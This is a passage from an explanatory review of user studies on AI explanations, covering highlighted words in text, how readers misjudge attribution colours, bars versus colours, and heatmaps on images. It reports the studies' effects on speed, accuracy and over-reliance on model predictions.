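|---|---|---|---|
| Books, compared with the model | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| Reviews, compared with the model | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Books, compared with the truth | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |
| Reviews, compared with the truth | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |

With COVAR, the rate of agreement with the model was 21 per cent higher for books and 260 per cent higher for reviews than without highlights. The rate of agreement with the true labels was 19 per cent higher for books and 113 per cent higher for reviews. The 113 per cent increase is the basis for the paper's claim that explanations more than doubled productivity.

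Little of the 260 per cent increase in the rate came from faster answers. Multiplying each rate by its response time gives the information per answer, which rose from about 0.18 to 0.48 bits. That alone would have raised the rate by about 170 per cent, and the shorter times alone by only 34 per cent. Likewise, productivity "more than doubled" in bits, while the number of correct labels per hour rose by 45 per cent.

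In a separate check, Schmidt and Biessmann highlighted random words in the book descriptions in yellow. The transfer rate was 4.5 per cent lower than with plain text, so highlighting alone does not help.

### The same gain from copying

The three highlighted words can reveal the model's answer. If they are "dull", "waste" and "awful", a worker can click "negative" without reading the rest of the review. Someone who did this perfectly would transfer one bit per review about the model's predictions. They would also match the model's accuracy of about 87 per cent and transfer about 0.44 bits per review about the true labels, more than the roughly 0.40 transferred by workers with COVAR highlights. Since the model was more accurate than unaided workers, copying it would have improved their accuracy as well as their speed. The better scores therefore can't show that people understood why the model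 made its predictions.

Schmidt and Biessmann used a trust coefficient to detect excessive copying, dividing the transfer rate for the model's predictions by the rate for the true labels. A value above 1 means people's answers carry more information about what the model predicted than about the truth. For reviews, the coefficient was 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with COVAR, so the COVAR highlights, which produced the biggest gains, also brought people's answers closest to the model's predictions. For books, it stayed near 0.95 in all three conditions.

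Response time cancels out of the coefficient because Schmidt and Biessmann's formula divides both rates by the same response time, although they argue that the coefficient also captures how long people take to decide. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects that the coefficient measures agreement, not reliance. Nobody in the experiment chose between the model's judgement and their own. A worker who independently misread the same sarcastic reviews as the model would look just as trusting as one who copied it.

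A more direct test is to count how often people repeat the model's wrong answers. Biessmann and Refiano (2019) did this for images in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, and found that the explanations that made people more accurate also tended to make them repeat more of the model's wrong predictions. This over-reliance is a likely risk with highlighted words too.

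The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the visual form, because the people with plain text received no information from the model. COVAR saved an average of 2.25 seconds per review, but the experiment did not test whether a printed line above the review, such as "Key words: dull, waste, awful", or just the word "negative", would have saved as much.

### Highlighting whole sentences

There seems to be no direct replication of the experiment from 2025 or 2026, though one could easily have been missed. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used a similar design in *More Than Words* to test whether highlighting sentences is better than highlighting single words. They argued that scattered words lose their context and are harder to take in than a continuous passage. Their model was BERT, a neural network that processes words in context. They highlighted the top 10 per cent of each text,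 either as single words or as sentences, and cut sentences short where necessary to keep the amount equal.

Each participant labelled 50 texts on Toloka, another platform for paid online work. One group labelled film reviews, and another labelled Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral in tone. Going by the numbers of labels, 43 people labelled the reviews and 39 the articles. The paper's times appear to be totals for all 50 texts, so the table shows them divided by 50.

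| | Plain text | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, correct labels | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Reviews, time per text | 42 s | 42 s | 42 s |
| Articles, correct labels | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Articles, time per text | 46 s | 63 s | 41 s |

For reviews, highlighting words saved no time, and people were less accurate than with plain text. This is the opposite of the 2019 result for the same kind of review. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights don't help when the task is already easy. Another possible reason is that, at 42 seconds per review, their participants had time to read most of the text and so had little need for highlights. There was also more highlighting, with about 23 words (ten per cent) marked in an average review rather than three.

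Sentences did better than words in both tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 22-second difference in time for the articles is large, but it comes from groups of 12 and 15 people whose individual times varied greatly.

For the articles, Zafar and colleagues report that sentences raised the information transfer rate by over 150 per cent compared with words, although accuracy rose by only four points, from 61 to 65 per cent. Small changes in accuracy have a large effect on this measure when people are close to guessing. An answer that is right 61 per cent of the time carries very little information, so an increase to 65 per cent nearly doubles it.

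### Meaningful colours and random ones

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) found the statistical analysis in the 2019 study insufficient. Its tests compared individual labels, although one worker could supply many of them. In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, they analysed the differences person by person instead. They also moved the task from the internet to a quiet room, where employees of a data science consultancy read texts on a screen and pressed one of two keys to answer. The paper describes 100 participants in one place and gives numbers adding up to 200 in another.

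Participants labelled 100 texts each. In one experiment they labelled film reviews by sentiment, and in the other two they labelled texts by film genre, choosing between horror and comedy in one and action and drama in the other. The words appeared in lighter or darker blue according to one of four sets of scores. Two sets came from LIME and SHAP, with negative values set to zero. A third came from attention, the numbers inside a language model that govern how much each word affects the processing of the others, and the fourth was random.

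| Average time | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10.52 s | 10.83 s | 10.74 s | 11.21 s |
| First genre experiment | 9.13 s | 8.72 s | 8.74 s | 8.79 s |
| Second genre experiment | 10.85 s | 11.25 s | 11.66 s | 12.28 s |

When the researchers accounted for text length and other factors, all three methods were significantly faster than random colours in the sentiment experiment and the second genre experiment, but none was in the first genre experiment. The savings were modest, at most 1.4 seconds. Accuracy differed little in most cases, and for sentiment it was about 95 to 96 per cent whatever the colouring. The researchers didn't tell participants in the sentiment experiment what the colours meant or ask them to hurry, so the benefit there didn't depend on explaining the display.

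This design changes only which words are coloured, so it shows that the choice of words matters, but it can't show that highlighting beats plain text, because nobody saw plain text. Random colours may slow people down, as they seem to have done with the book descriptions, and in that case part of the time saved comes from removing a distraction. The researchers also used only texts that the model had classified correctly, so participants never saw highlights supporting a wrong prediction and could follow the colours without risk.

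Longer texts took longer to label in all three experiments. The effect of the model's confidence is less clear. For sentiment, people answered faster when the model was more confident. Bhan and colleagues report the same for the genre experiments, but the average coefficients in their table show the opposite. They interpret the effect to mean that confident predictions come with better explanations. A simpler interpretation is that a review full of plain praise is easy for both the model and the reader. Their analysis of response times estimated a single effect of confidence for all the texts together, including those with random colours, so it can't distinguish between the two interpretations.

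### Highlights without a prediction to explain

Highlighting is much older than feature attribution, and some of the largest timed experiments on it did not involve explaining a model. *Open Response Explorer* (2026), a paper on a tool for reading students' written answers, cites eye-tracking research in which highlighting directed readers' attention productively. If highlights work mainly by directing attention, people should benefit from them no matter who or what chose the words.

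Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested highlights that people had made. Online workers had to decide whether a scientific abstract described a study of older adults, whether it described technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. Other workers had earlier marked the passages that supported their answers, and two researchers had judged which marks were useful. Workers then saw texts with no highlights, or with useful highlights on none, a third, two-thirds or all of the texts. Another group saw all the marks for each text combined. The main experiment collected 14,085 answers from 1,337 workers.

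Useful highlights saved time in two of the three tasks. The median time for the Amazon reviews fell from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds when all the highlights were useful. Highlights did not save significant time on the question about older adults, perhaps because workers could scan the abstract for an age. Useful highlights did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, but bad ones sometimes reduced it. Ramírez and colleagues report that an earlier study of privacy policies by Wilson and colleagues also found that highlighting saved time and left accuracy unchanged.

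Faster labelling does not necessarily mean better understanding. In the task about online social interaction, the fastest group was the one whose highlights were never useful. Its median time was 18.5 seconds, compared with 32.5 for plain text. Ramírez and colleagues think that these workers learned to ignore the highlights. That could explain why they were no slower than the people with plain text, but not why they were 14 seconds faster. Some of them may have relied on the highlighted passage and stopped reading. In this group, texts with misleading highlights had an F1 score of 0.33, compared with 0.72 for plain text. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1.

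In a follow-up, the researchers made the task more demanding by putting six long abstracts on each page, with useful highlights on 83 per cent of them. The median time was 23.4 seconds without highlights and 13.1 seconds with them, a reduction of 44 per cent, and median accuracy was 67 per cent in both cases. However, only 23 per cent of the workers assigned to plain text took on the task, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw highlights, so the two groups may have differed in patience or skill.

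The researchers also tested programs that highlighted summary sentences or likely answers to the question. Between 18 and 62 per cent of these highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task. They still saved time on the question about online social interaction, but for the Amazon reviews people were faster only when the researchers had selected the useful ones.

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, came closer to comparing highlights with words. They had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts appeared alone, and a third came with a paragraph from the policy that the post supposedly broke. The rest had coloured tags that marked the relevant words and identified their role, such as the target of the abuse or a dehumanising comparison. Human annotators created the original tags because the best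 model was too unreliable. The researchers deliberately made some of the explanations wrong.

The moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average. The tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 per cent, with no significant change in accuracy. The policy paragraph made no measurable difference to their speed. Nine moderators were significantly faster with tags, thirteen showed no clear change, and three were slower. All three had seen the tagged posts first, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

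The two explanations differed in content as well as format, so the result doesn't show that highlights are quicker than text. The tags pointed to particular words in the post. The paragraph stated a general rule that experienced moderators already knew, and most of them said they looked at it only when in doubt. A fairer written version would have been a short sentence naming the target and type of abuse in that post, but no group of moderators received one.

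## How readers misjudge highlighted words

The labelling experiments measured whether people chose the right category and how many seconds they needed. A person can do well on both measures without reading the highlights correctly, because any mark that points to a useful word will help. But a feature attribution is also supposed to show how much each word mattered to the model. If "amazing" has a score of 0.8 and "job" a score of 0.4, readers should conclude that "amazing" mattered clearly more. Schuff and colleagues tested whether readers of highlights draw such conclusions. Readers mostly did, but their judgements also depended on things unrelated to the score, such as the word's length.

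### Rating one word at a time

In the main study, 50 Mechanical Turk workers each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, such as "Absolutely amazing job!" Every word had a red background of varying strength. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

The researchers drew the scores at random instead of taking them from a model, with new scores for every worker, so deep red was as likely to fall on "the" or a full stop as on "amazing". On average, long words scored no higher than short ones. If workers rated long words as more important, the cause had to be how they read the display. The researchers also used a font whose letters all have the same width, so the size of each coloured patch depended only on the number of letters.

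Each person should give the same rating to words with the same score, however else the words differ. Ratings may still vary between people, because the scale has no correct answers. One person may rate a medium red 4 and another may rate it 5, and a cautious person may give low ratings throughout.

### Separating the colour from everything else

Comparing the average ratings of long and short words would not be enough to test this, because long words also tend to be rarer and to play different roles in a sentence. Schuff and colleagues therefore used a generalized additive mixed model, which estimates all the influences together. It assumes that behind each rating there is a continuous impression of importance, *z*, which is a sum of separate contributions:

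$$z = f_1(\text{score}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{rank}) + \dots + \text{person} + \text{noise}$$

Rank is the word's place when the sentence's words are sorted by strength of colour. Each *f* is a curve that the software fits to the ratings. The curves can bend, so the contribution of word length can rise and then fall, but the software flattens a curve if the data don't support a slope. The person term allows for people who rate everything highly and for people who respond more strongly than others to colour. The full model also includes terms for pairs of factors that act together.

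Cut-off points then turn *z* into a rating. In this study, a *z* between 3.29 and 5.15 meant a 4, and one between 5.15 and 7.10 meant a 5. If a word's colour creates an impression of 5.0, the rating is a 4. If the word's length then adds 0.3, the rating becomes a 5, although the colour is the same. Any curve other than the score's therefore points to a distortion if it isn't flat.

### What changed the ratings

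Colour had by far the largest effect. Except at the very top of the range, a deeper red led to a higher rating, so people did understand the basic idea. Five other factors also had a significant effect.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise probably comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. The researchers cannot fully explain the fall.

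Rank mattered because people compared the colours with one another. The same red got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were redder. One worker counted four shades in "Absolutely amazing job!" and wrote that "Absolutely" seemed to be "the third darkest so that's why I chose 3". The display had no fixed reference, such as a sample of the deepest possible red. Comparing colours may also explain why words in longer sentences got lower ratings. A longer sentence has more shades, and Schuff and colleagues suggest that people then hesitate to give any of them the highest rating.

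Ratings also rose with practice over the 150 sentences and had not levelled off by the end. One worker commented partway through, "Now I understand the range of red colors better."

Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than more neutral words highlighted in the same colour. People were asked what was important to the model, but they partly answered with what would have been important to them. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop should matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Some workers also treated very pale highlights as no colour, so they could mistake a small contribution for none.

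The scores were random, so it isn't unreasonable to doubt a red full stop. The researchers ran two more studies to see how far the findings held elsewhere. In the first, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences after reading that the model checked facts. Word length, sentence length and practice again affected the ratings, but rank did not. Capital letters now affected them too. A word in all capitals gained 1.91 on the *z* scale, about one full rating step, though with a large margin of error. A capital first letter added about a quarter of a step.

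The other study used real attributions from a sentiment model, calculated with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from blank to complete. Word length and rank again had significant effects, and so did the word's frequency in the language. The effects of sentence length and practice were not significant, and the effect of sentiment was almost significant. People may rely less on their own opinion when the colours make sense, but the study had only 3,000 ratings of ordinary highlights, so it could have missed smaller effects.

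Word length was the only unwanted influence that appeared in all three studies. It also affects other displays that use words as graphical marks. In word clouds, where more important words appear in larger type, readers can mistake a word's length for its font size (Alexander, Chang and colleagues, *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, 2016). Designers who know of the problem don't always correct for it. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) describes a tool for exploring large collections of text and notes that the tool's yellow highlights don't adjust for word length.

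### Two attempts to repair the display

Schuff and colleagues also tested two remedies in the study with real attributions. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected colours.

Each word had its own bar in a strip separate from the text. The bottom of the strip represented a score of 0 and the top a score of 1, so readers had a fixed scale, which the colours lacked. Longer words also no longer got larger marks just because of their length.

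The second remedy kept the colours but adjusted them in advance to cancel out the expected errors. It used the statistical model from the first study and worked as follows:

1. The software predicts how important readers will find a word, given its colour, length, rank and other properties.
2. It predicts how important they would find the word's original score in a neutral setting, which serves as the target.
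3. If the first prediction is higher than the second, the software makes the word slightly paler. If it is lower, the software makes the word slightly redder.
4. It moves on to the next word and goes round the sentence repeatedly in ever smaller steps, because changing one colour can change the rank of all the others.

In formula form, the software tries to bring the following difference to zero for each word:

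$$b = u(s, x) - u(s_0, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *u* is the predicted impression, *s* the current strength of colour, *s*₀ the original score, *x* the word's actual properties and *x*<sub>ref</sub> those of the neutral setting. In a review reading "many thanks 2scompany ...", the model predicted that readers would overrate "thanks" and underrate the rest. After 100 rounds, "thanks" was paler and the other words were redder. In the reported examples, the procedure removed between 76 and 100 per cent of the bias, but this was measured only with the model that had predicted the bias.

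New readers were a harder test. The table shows which factors significantly affected their ratings with each display, besides the score itself.

| | Ordinary colours | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | no | yes |
| Rank | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Practice | no | yes | no |
| Sentence length | no | no | yes |
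| Sentiment | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | no | yes |

The bars removed the effect of word length, and people's ratings followed the score about as closely as with ordinary colours. But rank still affected the ratings, although the researchers had expected a fixed scale to prevent this. People apparently compare bars with their neighbours even when they could compare them with the top of the strip. Practice and the word's position also had significant effects with bars. In total, the bars had four distortions and the ordinary colours had three, but this count doesn't reflect the size of the effects. Sentiment also narrowly missed significance for both displays.

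The corrected colours did worst, with six. Word length still distorted the ratings, though differently, and people rated words more than half a rating step higher overall, with the increase concentrated among the faint colours. Schuff and colleagues credit the correction with removing the effect of practice, but this is weak evidence for it, because practice had no significant effect on the ordinary colours in this study either.

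The choice of neutral setting may be part of the problem. The researchers generated 10,001 random combinations of properties and chose the one with the median prediction for a score of 0.5. It described a word of about 25 letters in a sentence of about four words. They had left words of 20 or more letters out of the data used to fit the model, so the prediction for this setting was an extrapolation. In their view, the setting only has to be neutral, not realistic. But if the model's prediction for it was off, the target was wrong for every word the software corrected.

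The study doesn't show which display is quicker to read, because the researchers used the rating times only to discard ratings that took a minute or more.

### When the next word changes the rating

Words in a sentence are connected, unlike the separate bars for rooms and crime in the house example. Readers take "New York" as one name, but an attribution method may give "New" and "York" different scores. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether a word's colour affects how people judge the word beside it.

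The researchers used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and told participants that the model was separating facts from non-facts. The first experiment used random scores and had 64 participants with usable answers. The second used SHAP values and had 36. The researchers counted two adjacent words as a phrase if they formed a small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, like "ice hockey" or "New Zealand". Their statistical model controlled for the rated word's own colour, length and other properties to estimate the added effect of the neighbouring word's colour.

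When words were coloured by random scores, a left neighbour from the same phrase pulled a word's importance rating towards the neighbour's colour if the rated word had a medium shade. In "headquartered in New York since its IPO", for example, a deep red "New" would make a medium-shaded "York" seem more important. An unrelated neighbour on either side had the opposite effect, so a deep red "since" would make "York" seem less important. A right neighbour from the same phrase had no detectable effect, so the colour of "York" would not noticeably change how people judged "New".

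Jacovi and colleagues relate this to psychological research on how people make comparisons. When people look at something as a whole, they tend to judge one part as more like the others, but when they look at details, they notice differences and judge it as less like them. Readers may see a familiar phrase as a whole but compare two unrelated words with each other.

In the experiment with SHAP values, unlike the first, only a right neighbour from the same phrase had a significant effect. It pulled the ratings of faint words towards its own colour and pushed those of medium-coloured words away. The researchers suspect that the SHAP values of adjacent words are related, unlike random scores, which may explain the difference. The smaller number of participants could also have made the results less stable, and two of the three significant effects in the first experiment only just reached significance.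 The evidence that neighbouring colours can change a rating is therefore stronger than the evidence about which neighbour does so and in which direction. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as proof that the effect exists in one plausible setting.

Word length and practice affected the ratings in both of these experiments too, so the earlier findings hold for longer and drier sentences than those in reviews.

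The tool CafGa lets users give a phrase one score and one colour, which makes sense if readers understand the phrase as a unit. Then neither "New" nor "York" can raise or lower readers' rating of the other. But a deep red word next to the phrase could still make it look less important, and the phrase would also form a larger patch of colour than a single word.

### What five medical experts preferred

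The bars in the rating study removed the effect of word length, but the researchers didn't report whether people liked using them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) compared similar displays in a professional setting and asked how helpful and how tiring they were. Five medical experts each labelled 200 research articles, 1,000 in total, by reading the abstracts and choosing a type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. They worked on Epistemonikos, a platform many doctors use to find medical evidence, and saw a language model's predicted label and its probability.

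The importance scores were the model's attention weights, which Bhan and colleagues also used. Researchers disagree on whether such weights explain predictions at all. The software showed each word's weight in one of three ways: the shade of its background, the shade of its text, or a horizontal bar under it with a length proportional to the weight. In a fourth condition, the abstract was plain text.

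The experts found the bars least helpful, giving them average ratings between 1.57 and 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the type of article. Even the displays they preferred got poor ratings. Background colour scored 2.58 for systematic reviews and 2.09 for non-randomised trials, and text brightness scored about the same as background colour for non-randomised trials. But the predicted probability averaged more than 4 for every type of article. The model classified about 97 per cent of articles correctly in a separate test, so the experts may have had little need to look at individual words.

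The experts also filled in a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The table gives their average scores. High scores are bad in every column except the last, where the experts rated their own performance.

| | Mental demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
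| Text brightness | 49.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

The experts found background colour the least demanding and bars the most frustrating. They were least frustrated with plain text and rated their own performance highest with it. Carvallo and colleagues think this is because the experts were used to the normal version of the platform. Although the experts disliked the bars, they thought they had performed better with them than with background colour.

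Five people are too few for firm conclusions. The standard deviations in most of these columns are above 20 points, larger than nearly all the differences between the displays. One expert with a strong dislike of bars could have changed the averages considerably. In a second phase, the experts could choose a display or switch it off. A count of their choices would have been a useful check, but the paper doesn't include one.

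A more serious gap is that nobody tested whether the experts read the weights correctly. Bars should have had an advantage, since Cleveland and McGill ranked length well above shading for accuracy. The displays that felt easiest should therefore be the hardest to read amounts from. Both findings can hold, because an expert who only wants to know where to look in an abstract doesn't need exact amounts. Background colour makes the important words stand out, and *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) likewise describes text highlights as cues that catch the eye before the reader has started to search.

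Bars under words may also make the text harder to read. *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025) suggests that graphical marks near text slow readers down, which would matter more in a long medical abstract than in a four-word review. The two experiments also used different bars. Schuff and colleagues drew theirs in a strip with a fixed top and bottom, so readers could compare heights on one scale. The medical experts saw horizontal bars scattered through a paragraph, each starting under a different word, and had to compare lengths. Their dislike of these bars therefore may not apply to the bars Schuff and colleagues used.

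Background colour looks like the better choice for readers who want to find the words that mattered, and the labelling experiments indicate that well-chosen highlights can save a little time. Bars are safer if the reader needs to know whether a short word mattered as much as a long one. No experiment has yet measured reading time, effort and accuracy for both displays with the same people, so it is unknown how much extra time readers need to get the greater accuracy of bars.

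## Heatmaps on images: how they are drawn and what 68 user studies found

In a highlighted text, each word has one score and one patch of colour. A 224 by 224 photograph, a common size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, so software has to turn the scores into a heatmap before people can make sense of them. It can do this in many ways, and the viewer usually sees only the result. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and found that they sometimes helped people with a task, but often made no difference and sometimes made people worse at it.

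### From scores to colours

The attribution method determines how fine the scores are. Some methods score every pixel. Grad-CAM, which 57 per cent of the studies in the review used, often scores a grid of 7 by 7 squares, so each square covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photo. LIME groups neighbouring pixels into irregular patches and scores each patch.

Suppose a method divides a photo of a bird into 16 squares and gives the beak a score of 40. The table shows each square's score, row by row, and its colour strength in per cent under two settings.

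| | Scores | Colour, no clipping | Colour, clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 4, 2, −4 | 5, 10, 5, 0 | 20, 40, 20, 0 |
| Second row | 6, 40, 8, 2 | 15, 100, 20, 5 | 60, 100, 80, 20 |
| Third row | 4, 10, 8, 2 | 10, 25, 20, 5 | 40, 100, 80, 20 |
| Bottom row | −2, 6, 4, 0 | 0, 15, 10, 0 | 0, 60, 40, 0 |

In both versions, the software first sets negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does. The squares with −4 and −2 then look the same as the one with 0, so the viewer can't tell which parts of the photo lowered the model's confidence.

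Without clipping, the software divides every score by the highest one. The beak gets the full colour and no other square gets more than a quarter of it, so a viewer would probably conclude that the model relied on the beak. Clipping lowers every score above a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 10, six squares have at least 60 per cent of the full colour, and most of the bird seems to matter. The beak also has the same colour as the square below it, although the beak's score is four times as high.

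Clipping prevents a single extreme pixel from making the rest of the map almost invisible. Software often sets the threshold at a percentile, such as the value that 99 per cent of the pixels stay below, so the same colour can represent different scores in different photos. Even without clipping, the strongest red marks only the highest score in that photo, so the heatmap would look the same if all 16 scores were ten times smaller.

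The software then converts strength to colour, often on a scale from blue (weakest) through green and yellow to red (strongest). Some designers keep the negative scores and use red for regions that support the prediction and blue for regions that count against it. Blue can therefore mean either that a region is unimportant or that it counts against the prediction, depending on the heatmap.

A coarse grid would look blocky, so the software usually smooths it. For example, it draws the colour for 24 halfway between the centres of two squares with scores of 40 and 8. The smoothed heatmap looks more detailed than the scores are. Li (2021), in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, warns that smoothed heatmaps of birds easily drift from one part of the head to another. Li also describes a network for chest X-rays where Grad-CAM highlighted only the chest, while a finer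 heatmap showed that the network sometimes relied on printed characters in the corner.

Finally, the software lays the colours over the photo:

$$\text{displayed colour} = \alpha \cdot \text{heatmap colour} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{photo colour}$$

If α is 0.5, half of each pixel's color comes from the photo, so the same red looks lighter on snow than on black feathers. A higher α makes the heatmap clearer but hides more of the bird. Designers can avoid this by putting the heatmap next to the photo, but viewers then have to match places between the two pictures. Other designs in the reviewed studies blur or darken the unimportant regions, outline the important ones, or remove everything else.

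### Benefits, null results and costs

The review included only studies that measured how well people did a task with heatmaps and compared those heatmaps with something else. The heatmaps had to come from a real attribution method applied to a real neural network. The review excluded studies that only asked whether people liked or trusted the heatmaps. Müller searched four databases in February 2024, followed up citations, and found 52 suitable publications, most of them from after 2020, which reported the 68 studies.

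In 47 of the studies, researchers compared heatmaps with no explanation. The table shows how many of these found each result at least once.

| Effect of heatmaps on performance | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a study could have several results, such as a benefit when the network was wrong and no effect when it was right. Müller warns against overinterpreting them, since a large overall benefit counts the same as a small harm in one condition. The studies also vary in quality. Müller set no minimum standard, and only 53 per cent reported a statistical analysis.

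Ordinary heatmaps did worse than the alternative in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended heatmaps or with other methods, such as showing similar example images. However, many of the researchers were presenting a new method of their own and may have chosen tasks that suited it.

Only two studies compared visual forms. In one, radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones, and with ordinary heatmap colours than with red and blue for "fracture" and "no fracture". However, each difference appeared in only one group of radiologists. In the other study, it made no difference whether people saw a heatmap or a photo with the unimportant regions blurred.

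### Few studies measured time

Only ten of the 68 studies recorded how long people took, too few to establish whether heatmaps are quick to use. Müller cites three studies as evidence that heatmaps can slow people down or overload them. In one, experts looking for mines in sonar images took longer with heatmaps and were no more accurate. AI developers in another study found heatmaps laborious to use and were often unsure how to interpret them.

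In one exception, heatmaps made medical experts faster at grading an eye disease but also led them to diagnose it in healthy eyes.

People recognise everyday objects almost at once, so a heatmap on a photo of a dog may be one more thing to look at. The mine experts did not get faster with heatmaps either, even though a faint sonar echo takes much longer to judge and a heatmap could shorten the search. This suggests that finding the right spot was not their main difficulty, or that they didn't trust the heatmap enough to skip the rest of the image.

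### A sensible heatmap and a wrong answer

People tend to infer that the AI is right when a heatmap marks a plausible part of the photo, but a network can base its answer on a dog's head and still name the wrong breed. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues that Müller describes, heatmaps didn't help people identify dog breeds overall. They made people less accurate on the hardest images, which were photos altered to fool the network. Müller suspects that the heatmap led people who didn't know the breed to accept the network's answer.

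Better heatmaps don't necessarily solve this problem. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed heatmaps could make people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. In a study by Cau and colleagues, people with heatmaps agreed more with the AI when it was unsure and less when it was confident, the opposite of what a designer would want. Li reports that in many of his team's studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust in a network but did not help them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

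### Where heatmaps helped

The benefits of heatmaps depended mostly on the task. They helped more often when people had to judge the AI than when they had to classify the image themselves. They helped most consistently when people looked for biases, meaning cases where a network relies on something it shouldn't. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap that marks the snow shows this problem.

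Colin and colleagues ran three experiments in which people had to predict a network's answers. Heatmaps helped when the network had a bias, and when people had to learn how it correctly told two similar kinds of leaves apart. They didn't help when people had to work out why it kept confusing two similar species of fox. The heatmaps for right and wrong answers probably looked much the same, because the network used the same parts of the animal in both cases.

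Müller's explanation is that a heatmap shows where the important regions are but not how the network used them. In another study, heatmaps didn't help people guess someone's age from a photo. Most adults already know that wrinkles matter but have trouble turning them into a number of years. Distorted heatmaps did no harm either, so people probably made little use of the heatmaps.

By contrast, a beginner trying to tell two similar birds apart mostly needs to know where to look. People who received heatmaps as feedback during training later classified new images more accurately. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of heatmap also helped, but two other kinds led them to choose worse moves because they marked too few squares or too many. A badly chosen clipping threshold could have a similar effect.

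The benefit also depended on whether the AI was right. Heatmaps helped people judge the AI mainly when it was wrong, since the heatmap could reveal the mistake, but they helped people classify images only when the AI was right.

This account fits the results well, but Müller developed it after seeing them and had to judge each task's mental demands. It still needs testing in experiments that vary one of these factors at a time. The review also includes no studies published after February 2024, and most of those it includes tested explanations of types of image classifier that date from the mid-2010s.

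### The picture or the caption

Heatmaps did poorly in one test of bias detection. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photos with a word printed at the bottom. For one network the word always matched the photo, and for others the researchers replaced some or all of the captions with random words. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on photos without captions to find out which mattered more. A network that still did well relied on the picture.

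They then recruited 50 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three objects and two types of heatmap. In each task, the person saw four photos with their heatmaps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important to the network in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With 300 answers, six from each of 50 people, guessing would often produce a result that far from 50 per cent. For the cabs, the picture was more important to the network, but people who saw heatmaps for the network with matching captions thought the caption was. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

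The fault may lie in the scores rather than in how people read them. Li notes that many heatmap methods tend to mark strong edges whether or not the prediction depends on them, and printed letters consist of strong edges. The drawing could also mislead people, even if the scores were right. Suppose the caption covers 500 pixels with a score of 4 each and the cab covers 10,000 pixels with a score of 1 each. The cab's scores add up to 10,000 and the caption's to only 2,000, but the caption is the brightest part of the heatmap. Kim and colleagues did not report how long people took, so the experiment shows only that people can study heatmaps and learn almost nothing from them about the question they were asked.

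### Predicting whether the network will see a cat

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from heatmaps. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect the cat or horse in 14 new photos. For each photo, participants could study 12 similar examples and see whether the network had got them right. Half also saw a heatmap for every example, with red for regions that supported the label and blue for regions that counted against it. Nobody saw a heatmap for the new photo, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

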